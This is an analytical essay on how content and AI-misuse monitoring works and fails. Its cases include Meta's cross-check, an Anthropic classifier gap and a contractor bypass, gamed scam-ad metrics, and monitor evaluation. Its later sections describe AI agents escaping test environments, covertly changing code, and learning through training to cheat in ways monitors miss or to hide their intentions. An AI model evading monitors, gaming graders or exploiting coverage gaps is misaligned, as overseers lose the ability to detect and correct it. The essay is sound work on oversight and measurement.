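For years, Meta ran a programme called cross-check that treated some Facebook and Instagram accounts differently when Meta's systems flagged their posts. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed that the programme included millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

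Meta then asked the Oversight Board, a body set up to hold it accountable for its content decisions, to examine the programme. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes how the programme worked. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post if it appeared to break the rules, but if the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while more people reviewed it. Such a post could go through five reviews before Meta acted, and a single reviewer who found no violation could end the process.

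The lists included governments, politicians, news organisations, celebrities, businesses and advertisers. They also included accounts that Meta had often punished by mistake or that might create legal trouble. In choosing accounts, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a wrongful removal. Meta emphasised that cross-check protected journalists in conflict zones, but it had no systematic way of deciding which journalists or human rights defenders to list.

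Meta's monitor did see these posts, but enforcement lagged. The effect was similar to missing them because, as Meta acknowledged, most views happen while a post is fresh. Reviewers took more than five days on average to reach a final decision, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. When the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent, the images received 56 million views before Meta removed them, a delay it blamed on a backlog.

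Meta had good reason to add extra review, because its first judgement was often wrong. Over about a year, the share of flagged posts that cross-check reviewers cleared varied between 30% and 90%. At 90%, the programme protected nine legitimate posts for every harmful one it left up, but at 30% it protected only three for every seven harmful ones. These figures assume that the cross-check reviewers were right, and Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether they were more accurate than its ordinary process.

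Meta also exempted particular accounts from particular penalties. Different teams added these exemptions separately, and some accounts ended up exempt from many kinds of penalties although nobody had decided that they should be.

The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt 11 in full and 15 in part, declined five, and was still assessing one. The table shows some of the recommendations most relevant to coverage.

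| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Don't leave potentially severe violations untouched during extra review | Accepted; Meta was already removing some extremely severe content |
| Clear the backlog without simply selecting fewer posts for review | Accepted |
| Search regularly for accidental exemptions from enforcement | Accepted |
| Publicly mark protected politicians, businesses and media accounts | Declined, partly because it could help people abuse the system |
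| Publish how many views harmful posts received while awaiting review | Declined |

The last refusal matters because the number of views would measure the damage from delay far better than the number of days. Meta already published prevalence, but that figure combines posts left up by cross-check with posts missed by its classifiers, so outsiders can't tell which problem to fix.

### Languages with fewer reviewers

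Cross-check was even slower for some countries where Meta had less expertise. Posts from Afghanistan and Syria waited about 17 days on average for a final decision. The first team with the power to order a removal had no language or regional expertise, so it relied on translations and explanations from another team.

Language can't explain all of the delay, because posts from the United States also took much longer than the overall average. Posts from countries at war may be harder to judge in any language. Meta promised to use reviewers who spoke the language and knew the region wherever possible, but warned that waiting for such a reviewer could take longer than using a translation.

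A shortage of reviewers also makes wrongful removals harder to correct. In a separate decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta to increase its capacity to recheck possibly mistaken removals across languages. Automated detection has also been uneven across languages. Some of the hate speech that Facebook removed in 2020, after extending its classifiers to more languages, would presumably have gone undetected before.

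AI developers could have the same problem if a monitor understands a language less well than the model it protects. Suppose a monitor has 95% recall in the languages used for 80% of harmful requests, and 50% recall in those used for the rest. Its overall recall is 86%. But if adversaries notice the difference and switch to the languages with lower recall, overall recall falls towards 50% without any change to the monitor. Developers would need to test recall in each language separately, including languages that few of their customers use.

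### Communities that move after a ban

A platform can also push harmful activity to places it doesn't monitor by banning the people responsible. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver et al., 2020) followed two communities from Reddit to their own websites. The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved after February 2020, when Reddit stopped most of its users from posting. Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of relationships, moved after Reddit banned it in November 2017.

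The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it, using more than six million posts. To see how individuals changed, they matched users who had the same name on both sites. The first three rows of the table show changes relative to the average before the move.

| Change after the move | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | down 55% | down 73% |
| Posts per active user | up 31% | up 123% |
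| Share of toxic posts among those mentioning favourite targets | up 42% | no significant change |
| Posts by a typical matched user | down 43% | down 31% |

Average posting per user rose after the move, mainly because the most active users were the ones who moved. Individually, those users tended to post less than before. On The_Donald, posts about favourite targets such as Democrats became more toxic. If those posts did not become a larger share of all posts, the 55% drop in posting would have more than offset this, leaving about 36% fewer toxic posts about those targets.

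This is fairly good evidence that a ban can reduce harmful activity overall, even when a community has somewhere else to go. But the study measured posts, not what members did offline. Both communities also had leaders who organised a move to a public website. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose these communities partly because of that move, since a community that scattered into private channels would have been much harder to study.

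The finding is less encouraging for AI developers. A forum that moves loses much of its appeal when most of its members don't follow, but someone who wants an AI model to write malware doesn't need other users. If a developer bans that person, they can get the same help from any other model that is capable enough and willing to answer, though they may lose time and money or end up with a worse model.

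### Eleven months without a biology filter

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons weren't running on any of the traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors hired through outside vendors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company began deploying models with these classifiers, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes the risk report that Anthropic published that August. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

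The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached any system for reviewing misuse. Because the gap had existed since the classifiers were first deployed, there was no sudden drop in blocked requests to alert anyone.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic relied on the vendors to vet the contractors, and many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic's risk report considers. The company acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

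Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations containing information that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

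The search makes widespread misuse unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a few cases. It could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised. It was also least thorough with red-teaming, even though Anthropic had identified a red-teaming job as a route an attacker could use. Such a job would give someone an excuse to ask dangerous questions. If three of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time.

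Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more worried that the discovery was evidence of other gaps it didn't know about. Its previous risk report, from February 2026, didn't cover the contractors' platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

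In Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, outside testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the two-stage weapons filter, but tens of thousands of contractors had access to models without such a filter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

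A second incident supports his view. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, and no biology classifier blocked its answers. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's flag and Meta's overlapping exemptions were both exceptions that employees had created for ordinary reasons, and both turned off more protection than anyone intended. Testing the classifier more thoroughly would not have exposed either problem. A developer could look for such gaps by comparing the number of exchanges its models produce with the number its monitor scores, and investigating any difference. It could also send harmless test requests, which should trigger the monitor, through every route to the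 model, including those for staff, contractors and outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents.

### Customers who keep their own data

Some gaps exist because customers ask for them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention, which means an AI company discards their prompts and the model's answers after analysing them. A classifier can still block a single dangerous exchange, but nobody can later look for a pattern across many exchanges.

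On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for most business customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5. The company would keep their data for 30 days to look for such patterns and for signs of stolen login details, which are hard to detect without a record of each customer's normal use. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, objected.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company worked out with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the records of their traffic in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.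 *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in November 2026. The Stack notes that OpenAI introduced a similar policy shortly before Anthropic announced its own.

The design restores much of the coverage that zero retention removes, but the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank, for example, knows what its employees are supposed to be doing and has good reason to act if a thief is using its account. But its security team may know much less about biological weapons, and most of the flags it receives may be false alarms.

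The arrangement is weakest when the customer is a company set up to misuse Claude. Such a company could ignore a flag about its own behaviour, and the flag might help it avoid detection next time. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which customers are eligible. If customers don't report what their investigations find, Anthropic also loses confirmed examples that it could use to improve its monitors.

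Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention, so Anthropic couldn't look for patterns across their past conversations. Like cross-check, this gave selected customers an exception partly for business reasons. But it was narrower, because zero retention doesn't turn off the classifiers that block individual requests.

### Open-weight models

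When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider monitors what they do with it. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't see how people use their copies. If the developer later discovers a dangerous weakness, it can't add a classifier to those copies.

Even a perfect monitor can catch only the requests sent to the service it monitors. If half of all requests for help with cyberattacks go to open-weight models, monitors on commercial services can catch at most the other half. Stricter commercial monitoring may also lead more attackers to switch to open-weight models.

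Copying Claude's abilities could make other models more attractive to people who want to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic worries that companies using networks of fraudulent accounts to train models on Claude's answers could reproduce its dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If one of those companies released its model's weights, anyone could use those abilities without Anthropic being able to monitor them.

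## How safety metrics mislead and are gamed

For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers weren't running on its contractors' conversations, but this had no effect on their test scores. Many safety figures leave out failures of this kind, and a company can improve some figures without making anyone safer. Platforms have published such figures for years, and leaked documents show how much the companies' internal estimates sometimes differed from them.

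### Finding posts before users do

Facebook long promoted its proactive rate, the share of removed items that it found before a user reported them:

proactive rate = removed items that the platform found first / all removed items.

The proactive rate doesn't measure how many violating posts a platform misses. Suppose people publish 100,000 posts that break a platform's rules. The platform removes 5,000 of them, and its software found 4,850 of those before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, but recall, the share of all violating posts that the platform removed, is 5%. The other 95,000 posts don't enter the calculation of the proactive rate, so it would still be 97% if there were a million missed posts.

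Worse moderation can even raise the proactive rate. If this platform stopped reading user reports, it would lose the 150 removals that depended on them, and the rate would rise to 100%.

The rate is useful for measuring how far a platform depends on its users to find harm, which matters when a post's audience doesn't want to report it. But someone who reads that 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed was found before users reported it could easily think that Facebook finds 97% of all hate speech.

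Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6% when it began publishing the figure and over 97% by 2021. In October 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported internal estimates from documents that Frances Haugen had disclosed. A senior engineer had estimated in 2019 that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 2% of the views of hate speech. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

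These estimates and the published rate can both be true, just as the same posts give both 97% and 5% in the invented example. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the internal figures covered only posts removed by AI and left out other actions, such as showing a post to fewer people. Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice-president, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. He argued that the best measure was prevalence, the share of views that were of hate speech. It had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters, to about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000.

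Stone had a point, because a post that hardly anyone sees does little damage even if it stays up. Rosen was also right that prevalence is the better measure. But low prevalence doesn't mean removals were effective. If the removed posts would otherwise have received 4% of all views of hate speech, removing them lowered prevalence only from about 0.052% to 0.05%. Showing posts to fewer people may have achieved more, but most of what people look at on Facebook was never hate speech.

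### Sampling what people see

To estimate prevalence, a platform draws a random sample of views and pays people to label what each viewer saw. The estimate is the share they label harmful. Because the sample comes from what remained on the site, it includes posts that both the classifiers and users missed.

Measuring rare harms requires large samples. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 views contains about five harmful ones, but chance could easily make it two or nine. A sample of a million views contains about 500, and chance will rarely change that by more than a tenth.

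A larger sample doesn't fix labelling mistakes, however. Let *π* be the true prevalence. Let sensitivity be the share of harmful views that the labellers recognise (their recall), and specificity the share of harmless views that they correctly label harmless. Then

observed share = *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity).

The first part comes from harmful views and the second from harmless views that the labellers got wrong. Solving for *π* gives

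*π* = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the Rogan–Gladen formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose labellers mark 0.15% of views as harmful, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The true prevalence is then (0.15% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%), or about 0.056%, just over a third of the measured rate. In a sample of a million views, about 556 would be harmful. The labellers would catch about 500 of those and wrongly mark about 1,000 harmless views, so two-thirds of their "harmful" labels would be mistakes.

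The result is extremely sensitive to specificity, as the table shows for the same observed share of 0.15% and the same sensitivity of 90%.

| Labellers' specificity | Estimated true prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0.056% |
| 99.95% | 0.111% |
| 100% | 0.167% |

To use the formula, a platform therefore has to know its labellers' error rate to within a few cases in 10,000. It can ask experts to relabel part of the sample, but the experts may disagree too. Facebook's early employees agreed on child abuse material only about 40% of the time.

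Small changes in labelling can also look like large changes in harm. Meta's 2025 figures for violent and graphic content rose by about 0.1 percentage points, and much of that rise came from a change in labelling. If reviewers wrongly marked just one more view in every thousand as harmful, the figures would rise by this much. But the new labels may instead have been more accurate, in which case the earlier figures were too low.

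Even a perfectly labelled sample can give a false impression of progress. If a platform doubles the number of harmless videos people watch, prevalence falls by almost half, even though people see as much harmful material as before. Prevalence is also an average, so it hides the fact that some people see far more harm than others. And because a platform can count only what its rules prohibit, measured prevalence would exclude even a common kind of fraud if the rules didn't cover it.

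### Meta's income from scam advertising

All of these problems affected Meta's handling of fraudulent advertisements. In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of reports based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the reports among that year's winning work.

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. People who clicked on one were likely to see more, because Meta's software chooses ads based on each user's interests.

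Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. That threshold minimizes expected harm if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone. An advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraudster could keep advertising, but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. Stone told Reuters that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

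Revenue also limited enforcement more directly. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from blocking scams counted toward this limit, as did revenue lost from blocking honest advertisements by mistake, so even a classifier with perfect precision could have reached it. Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

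He also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025 and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Neither of those figures measures how much fraud remained. The number of removals leaves out what Meta missed, just as the proactive rate does. It also can't be compared directly with 15 billion views a day, because people may see one advertisement millions of times. The fall in reports is more encouraging, but it could mean either that people saw fewer scams or that they had given up reporting them. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%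 of those reports. These were about messages rather than advertisements, but users who got no answer may not have bothered to report advertisements either.

Meta's rules left out some obvious fraud. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23%, or about 34, broke its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as large technology companies. Labellers who applied those policies perfectly to a random sample would have counted less than a quarter of such scams as violations.

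The second investigation covered Chinese advertisers, who brought Meta more than $18 billion in revenue in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of that revenue came from scams and other banned advertisements. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta had a useful measure in this case and could see from it that enforcement worked.

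### Cleaning up the search results

A company can mislead people with an honestly calculated figure, as the proactive rate shows. Manipulating a figure means changing it without a matching change in the harm it is supposed to measure. The third Reuters investigation, published on December 31, 2025, described something much closer to manipulation.

Anyone can search the ads on Meta's platforms through its public Ad Library. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using the library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would be expensive and reduce its revenue. Its staff therefore identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared.

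Within a few months, the staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta added the method to a worldwide "playbook" for dealing with regulators and listed likely search terms for other countries.

Stone called it disingenuous to suggest this was misleading. Meta deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and he argued that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall.

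That would be a good argument if Meta had chosen its searches to find as many scams as possible. But suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running in a country and the regulator's usual searches find 200 of them. Deleting those 200 reduces the regulator's count to zero but the real total by only 2%. The regulator treated its searches as a sample of the whole platform, and they stopped being a fair sample once Meta cleaned up those results. According to Meta's documents, the purpose was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

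Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active advertisements by default, and past scams no longer appeared unless somebody looked for them. It then reran its enforcement checks on any advertisement that appeared in a new search. This removed some real fraud, but a regulator could now make the results look cleaner just by searching.

A metric can also be accurate for one country but misleading about the world. Meta's tests found that advertiser verification quickly cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in Taiwan and Singapore, where it was compulsory. However, Meta's software then showed many of the blocked advertisements more often to people in other countries. Adding up national reductions like these would therefore overstate the worldwide benefit.

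### Europe's database of decisions

The European Union requires platforms to publish far more detail than Meta's summary reports contain. When large platforms give users a statement of reasons, the Digital Services Act requires them to send it to a public database, which opened in September 2023.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million of these statements from the first two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, formerly Twitter. Most platforms reported finding and judging the majority of violations automatically, whereas X reported using no automation.

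This large difference may arise because TikTok has more harmful content, stricter rules or better detection than X, or because it records several decisions where X would record one. The database records what platforms restricted but not what they missed, so researchers can't use it to calculate recall or prevalence. It may also omit a lot of bulk spam, because platforms don't have to give reasons for restricting it.

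In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million records from the eight largest social networks, covering the database's first 100 days, with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X. They partly blamed the design of the database, which didn't always fit what platforms needed to report.

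The database lets outsiders find such inconsistencies, which they could not have found in a single published percentage. But the companies still fill in every record themselves. Checking the database against a company's reports can reveal contradictions, but both can be wrong even when they agree.

### When one classifier grades another

A proactive rate, the share of known violations that a company found before any user reported them, is of little use to AI developers. In a private conversation, the person who wants help with malware is usually the only user who sees the answer, and that person won't report it. Almost all known cases are therefore ones the developer found itself, so its rate would be high even if it missed most violations.

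Prevalence sampling is also much harder for the rarest harms. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of a million contains about ten. Labellers who correctly clear 99.9% of harmless exchanges would still wrongly flag about 1,000, too many for any formula to correct for reliably. Developers can still use sampling for more common problems such as spam or scams.

For rare misuse, comparing one automated monitor with another takes fewer resources. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation.

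This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. The assessments should also improve with each new model, since the same model holds the conversation and assesses it.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, not recall.

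Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 600 of them. Self-assessment catches 78% of those 600, or 468. It might catch all of the other 400 or none of them, so its recall could be between 47% and 87%. Its recall would be 78% only if it also caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

It is probably worse at those, because a disguise that fools one language model often fools another. And if a user has persuaded Claude that a dangerous request is innocent, Claude may well repeat that judgement when it assesses the same conversation. Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from the monitor in Claude Code for a similar reason.

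But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it can't simply be a weaker copy of the stronger classifier. If Anthropic also used the stronger classifier to decide what counted as a false positive, some of those apparent false positives may have been real misuse that only self-assessment detected.

A 1% false-positive rate would still be far too high for blocking conversations automatically. The method is better suited to choosing conversations for a second look, which is the intended use of the priority scores.

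To estimate recall, Anthropic would have to have experts review a weighted sample that included conversations neither monitor flagged. For the rarest harms, even that sample might contain too few harmful cases. The alternative is to create harmful cases and count how many the monitor catches, but the result then depends on how good the invented attacks are.

### Defences that passed weak tests

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Claims that one monitor is better than another also rest on such tests. A developer can get an excellent score by improving the monitor or by testing it with weak attacks, and may do the latter by accident.

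Computer vision researchers have had this problem for years. Carlini, a security researcher who later helped write the self-assessment paper, described in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* how tiny changes to a picture can fool a classifier. One classifier correctly recognised a cat with 88% confidence, then labelled an almost identical picture as guacamole with 99% confidence.

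Attackers usually fool an image classifier with the same method used to train it. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, while an attacker adjusts the picture instead, to increase them. Anyone who can train the classifier can therefore also attack it, which makes a defence unusually easy to test. Researchers nevertheless kept publishing defences that failed as soon as somebody attacked them properly.

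Carlini found a fault in the attack used to test a defence published at a leading computer security conference. The classifier labelled about 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. Under the attack supplied with the paper, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. That should have been a warning, since an attack that makes a classifier more accurate isn't working. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

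Carlini had heard the objection that one badly tested paper doesn't prove much about a whole field, so the talk also covered the best defences, all measured with the same strong attack. In 2020 they seemed to be improving steadily, but progress almost stopped over the next four years. By then researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem.

Carlini expected language models to be harder to test than image classifiers. It is easy to check whether a classifier has mistaken a cat for guacamole, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer amounts to instructions for a bomb. Text is also made of separate words, so an attacker can't change it by tiny amounts, as they can with an image. Carlini could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

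He also acknowledged that defending text may be easier, because there are far fewer ways to vary a sentence than a picture. The attackers in this research could also inspect the whole classifier and change any part of the picture, while someone trying to get past Anthropic's monitors sees only the replies. AI monitors may therefore hold up better than the image defences did, but a good score against weak attacks would not show whether they do.

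The measured miss rates of AI monitors, too, can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that a single monitor missed up to 23% of attacks, depending on how the test cases were produced. Its lowest miss rate was 0.2%, according to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

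A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says who produced the attacks, how long they had and what they could learn from each failed attempt. The worst result is more useful than the average if real attackers will copy whatever works. Testing on attacks invented after the monitor was trained, as with the later Android malware, also prevents a developer from scoring the monitor on attacks it was trained to catch.

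Anthropic has tried to strengthen the attacks it uses in testing. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared the system with the bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and met the goal in October, almost three months early.

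That is a much more demanding standard than a fixed list of old jailbreaks. However, like self-assessment's 78%, it compares one imperfect way of finding weaknesses with another, so a jailbreak that both methods missed would not affect the result. In an earlier version of the filter, outside experts found universal jailbreaks after bounty participants had failed to find any. Anthropic also hopes to stay ahead of government-backed attackers, who may have skills that bounties don't attract. The company itself judged whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'.

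### Letting outsiders measure

Outside checks help only if the people doing them can question what a figure measures. In 2022 Meta published an audit in which the accounting firm EY concluded that the company's enforcement figures were fairly stated. An auditor could reach the same conclusion about the 97% proactive rate in the invented example, because the arithmetic is correct.

AI companies have begun to offer deeper access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it is doing this because making all the evidence public would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. METR will publish its risk assessments. It has already used its access to conclude, partly from unpublished examples, that Anthropic's monitoring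 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic argues that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But evaluators still depend on the company for access, and one who expects to lose that access after a harsh report has a reason to be lenient.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that developers make specific claims for evaluators working inside the company to test. These include claims that monitors cover every place where the company uses its models internally, that they would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and that they can themselves be trusted. Separating coverage from detection makes sense given the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

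Evaluators should also avoid becoming as predictable as the Japanese regulators. If a developer knows which requests evaluators will send, it can train the monitor to catch those without making the rest of its traffic any safer. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a responsible company should normally fix the failures that evaluators report. Evaluators therefore need new attacks for each round, including some of kinds they have never reported to the developer.

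It also helps if outsiders can collect their own data. Taiwan built an AI system to scan the advertisements on Meta's platforms, so it doesn't have to rely on a few keyword searches. Outsiders can't scan private chatbot conversations this way. An evaluator could get closest by drawing a random sample directly from the developer's raw records, before any monitor or employee has decided which conversations to keep.

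## When the party being monitored is an AI agent

A spammer wants something the platform forbids, but an AI agent that does damage may only have made a mistake, and a monitor that looks for such mistakes has no adversary. Experience from platforms is harder to apply if an agent works against the people who oversee it.

Researchers have seen agents do this mainly in experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs, where some covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. Real incidents are harder to interpret. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, mentions one in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent might do that just to finish a task, but the victim suffers the same damage whatever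 the motive.

The table compares a person who evades a monitor with an agent that does.

| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| How the adversary adapts | Trial and error, and copying others | Mostly through training, which makes rewarded behaviour more common |
| Independent actors | Many people with different skills and aims | Many copies of a few models |
| What the defender can see | Posts or requests, and account details | Every command, often the written reasoning, and the model's internal activity |
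| Cost of one miss | Usually small, occasionally severe | Usually small, but rises with the agent's abilities and access |
| Effect of a ban | Makes abuse more expensive | None on the agent, which has no account to lose, but the developer can withdraw the model |

### Adaptation through training

An agent can use trial and error within a task, as Claude Code does when auto mode blocks a command. It normally loses what it learns when the session ends, unless it has saved notes or the developer later trains on the record of the session.

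Training makes such changes last. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. If attempts that fool the grader score well, training makes them more common, whether or not the model intended to fool it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for how fast a behaviour spreads. If *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and *g* is how much better those attempts score than the rest, then

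change in log-odds ≈ 2*k* × *g* × *π*(1 − *π*),

where the log-odds are ln[*π*/(1 − *π*)] and *k* depends on the training method. For the same *g*, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts rise about 25 times as fast as those of one that appears in 1%. A behaviour that never appears can't spread, however well it would have scored.

The model's developers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately from both quantities than from the starting frequency alone. Facebook could not have predicted its phishers' next move this way, but an AI developer has a chance to spot a bad habit that training is about to reward and change the reward first.

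A habit can also spread without earning any reward itself. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded only the quality of an action and tracked a second trait that had no effect on the score. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If passing attempts are often ones in which the model worked out what the grader checks, training may strengthen that habit too.

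Using a monitor's flags as part of the reward can therefore train an agent to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a task, 80 are honest and score 0.5 on average. Another 18 cheat openly and score 0 because the monitor flags them. The last two cheat in a way the monitor misses and score 1. In a simplified model where each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its score, open cheating disappears after one round. Hidden cheating starts at one attempt for every 40 honest ones, and that ratio doubles each round. After six rounds, hidden cheating makes up about 62% of all attempts, while the share the monitor flags has fallen from 18% to zero.

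Real training changes a model much more gradually. The outcome here also depends on the two hidden cheats, since without them the same training would have removed cheating altogether. But Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that strong training pressure against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

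A developer can keep a monitor's flags out of training to avoid this. But if it trains several versions of a model and releases the one the monitor flags least, it still selects for whatever the monitor misses, though much more weakly. Platforms do something similar when they ban the clumsiest spammers and leave the skilled ones active.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model could learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it could learn to work out what any grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team checked it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the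 same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

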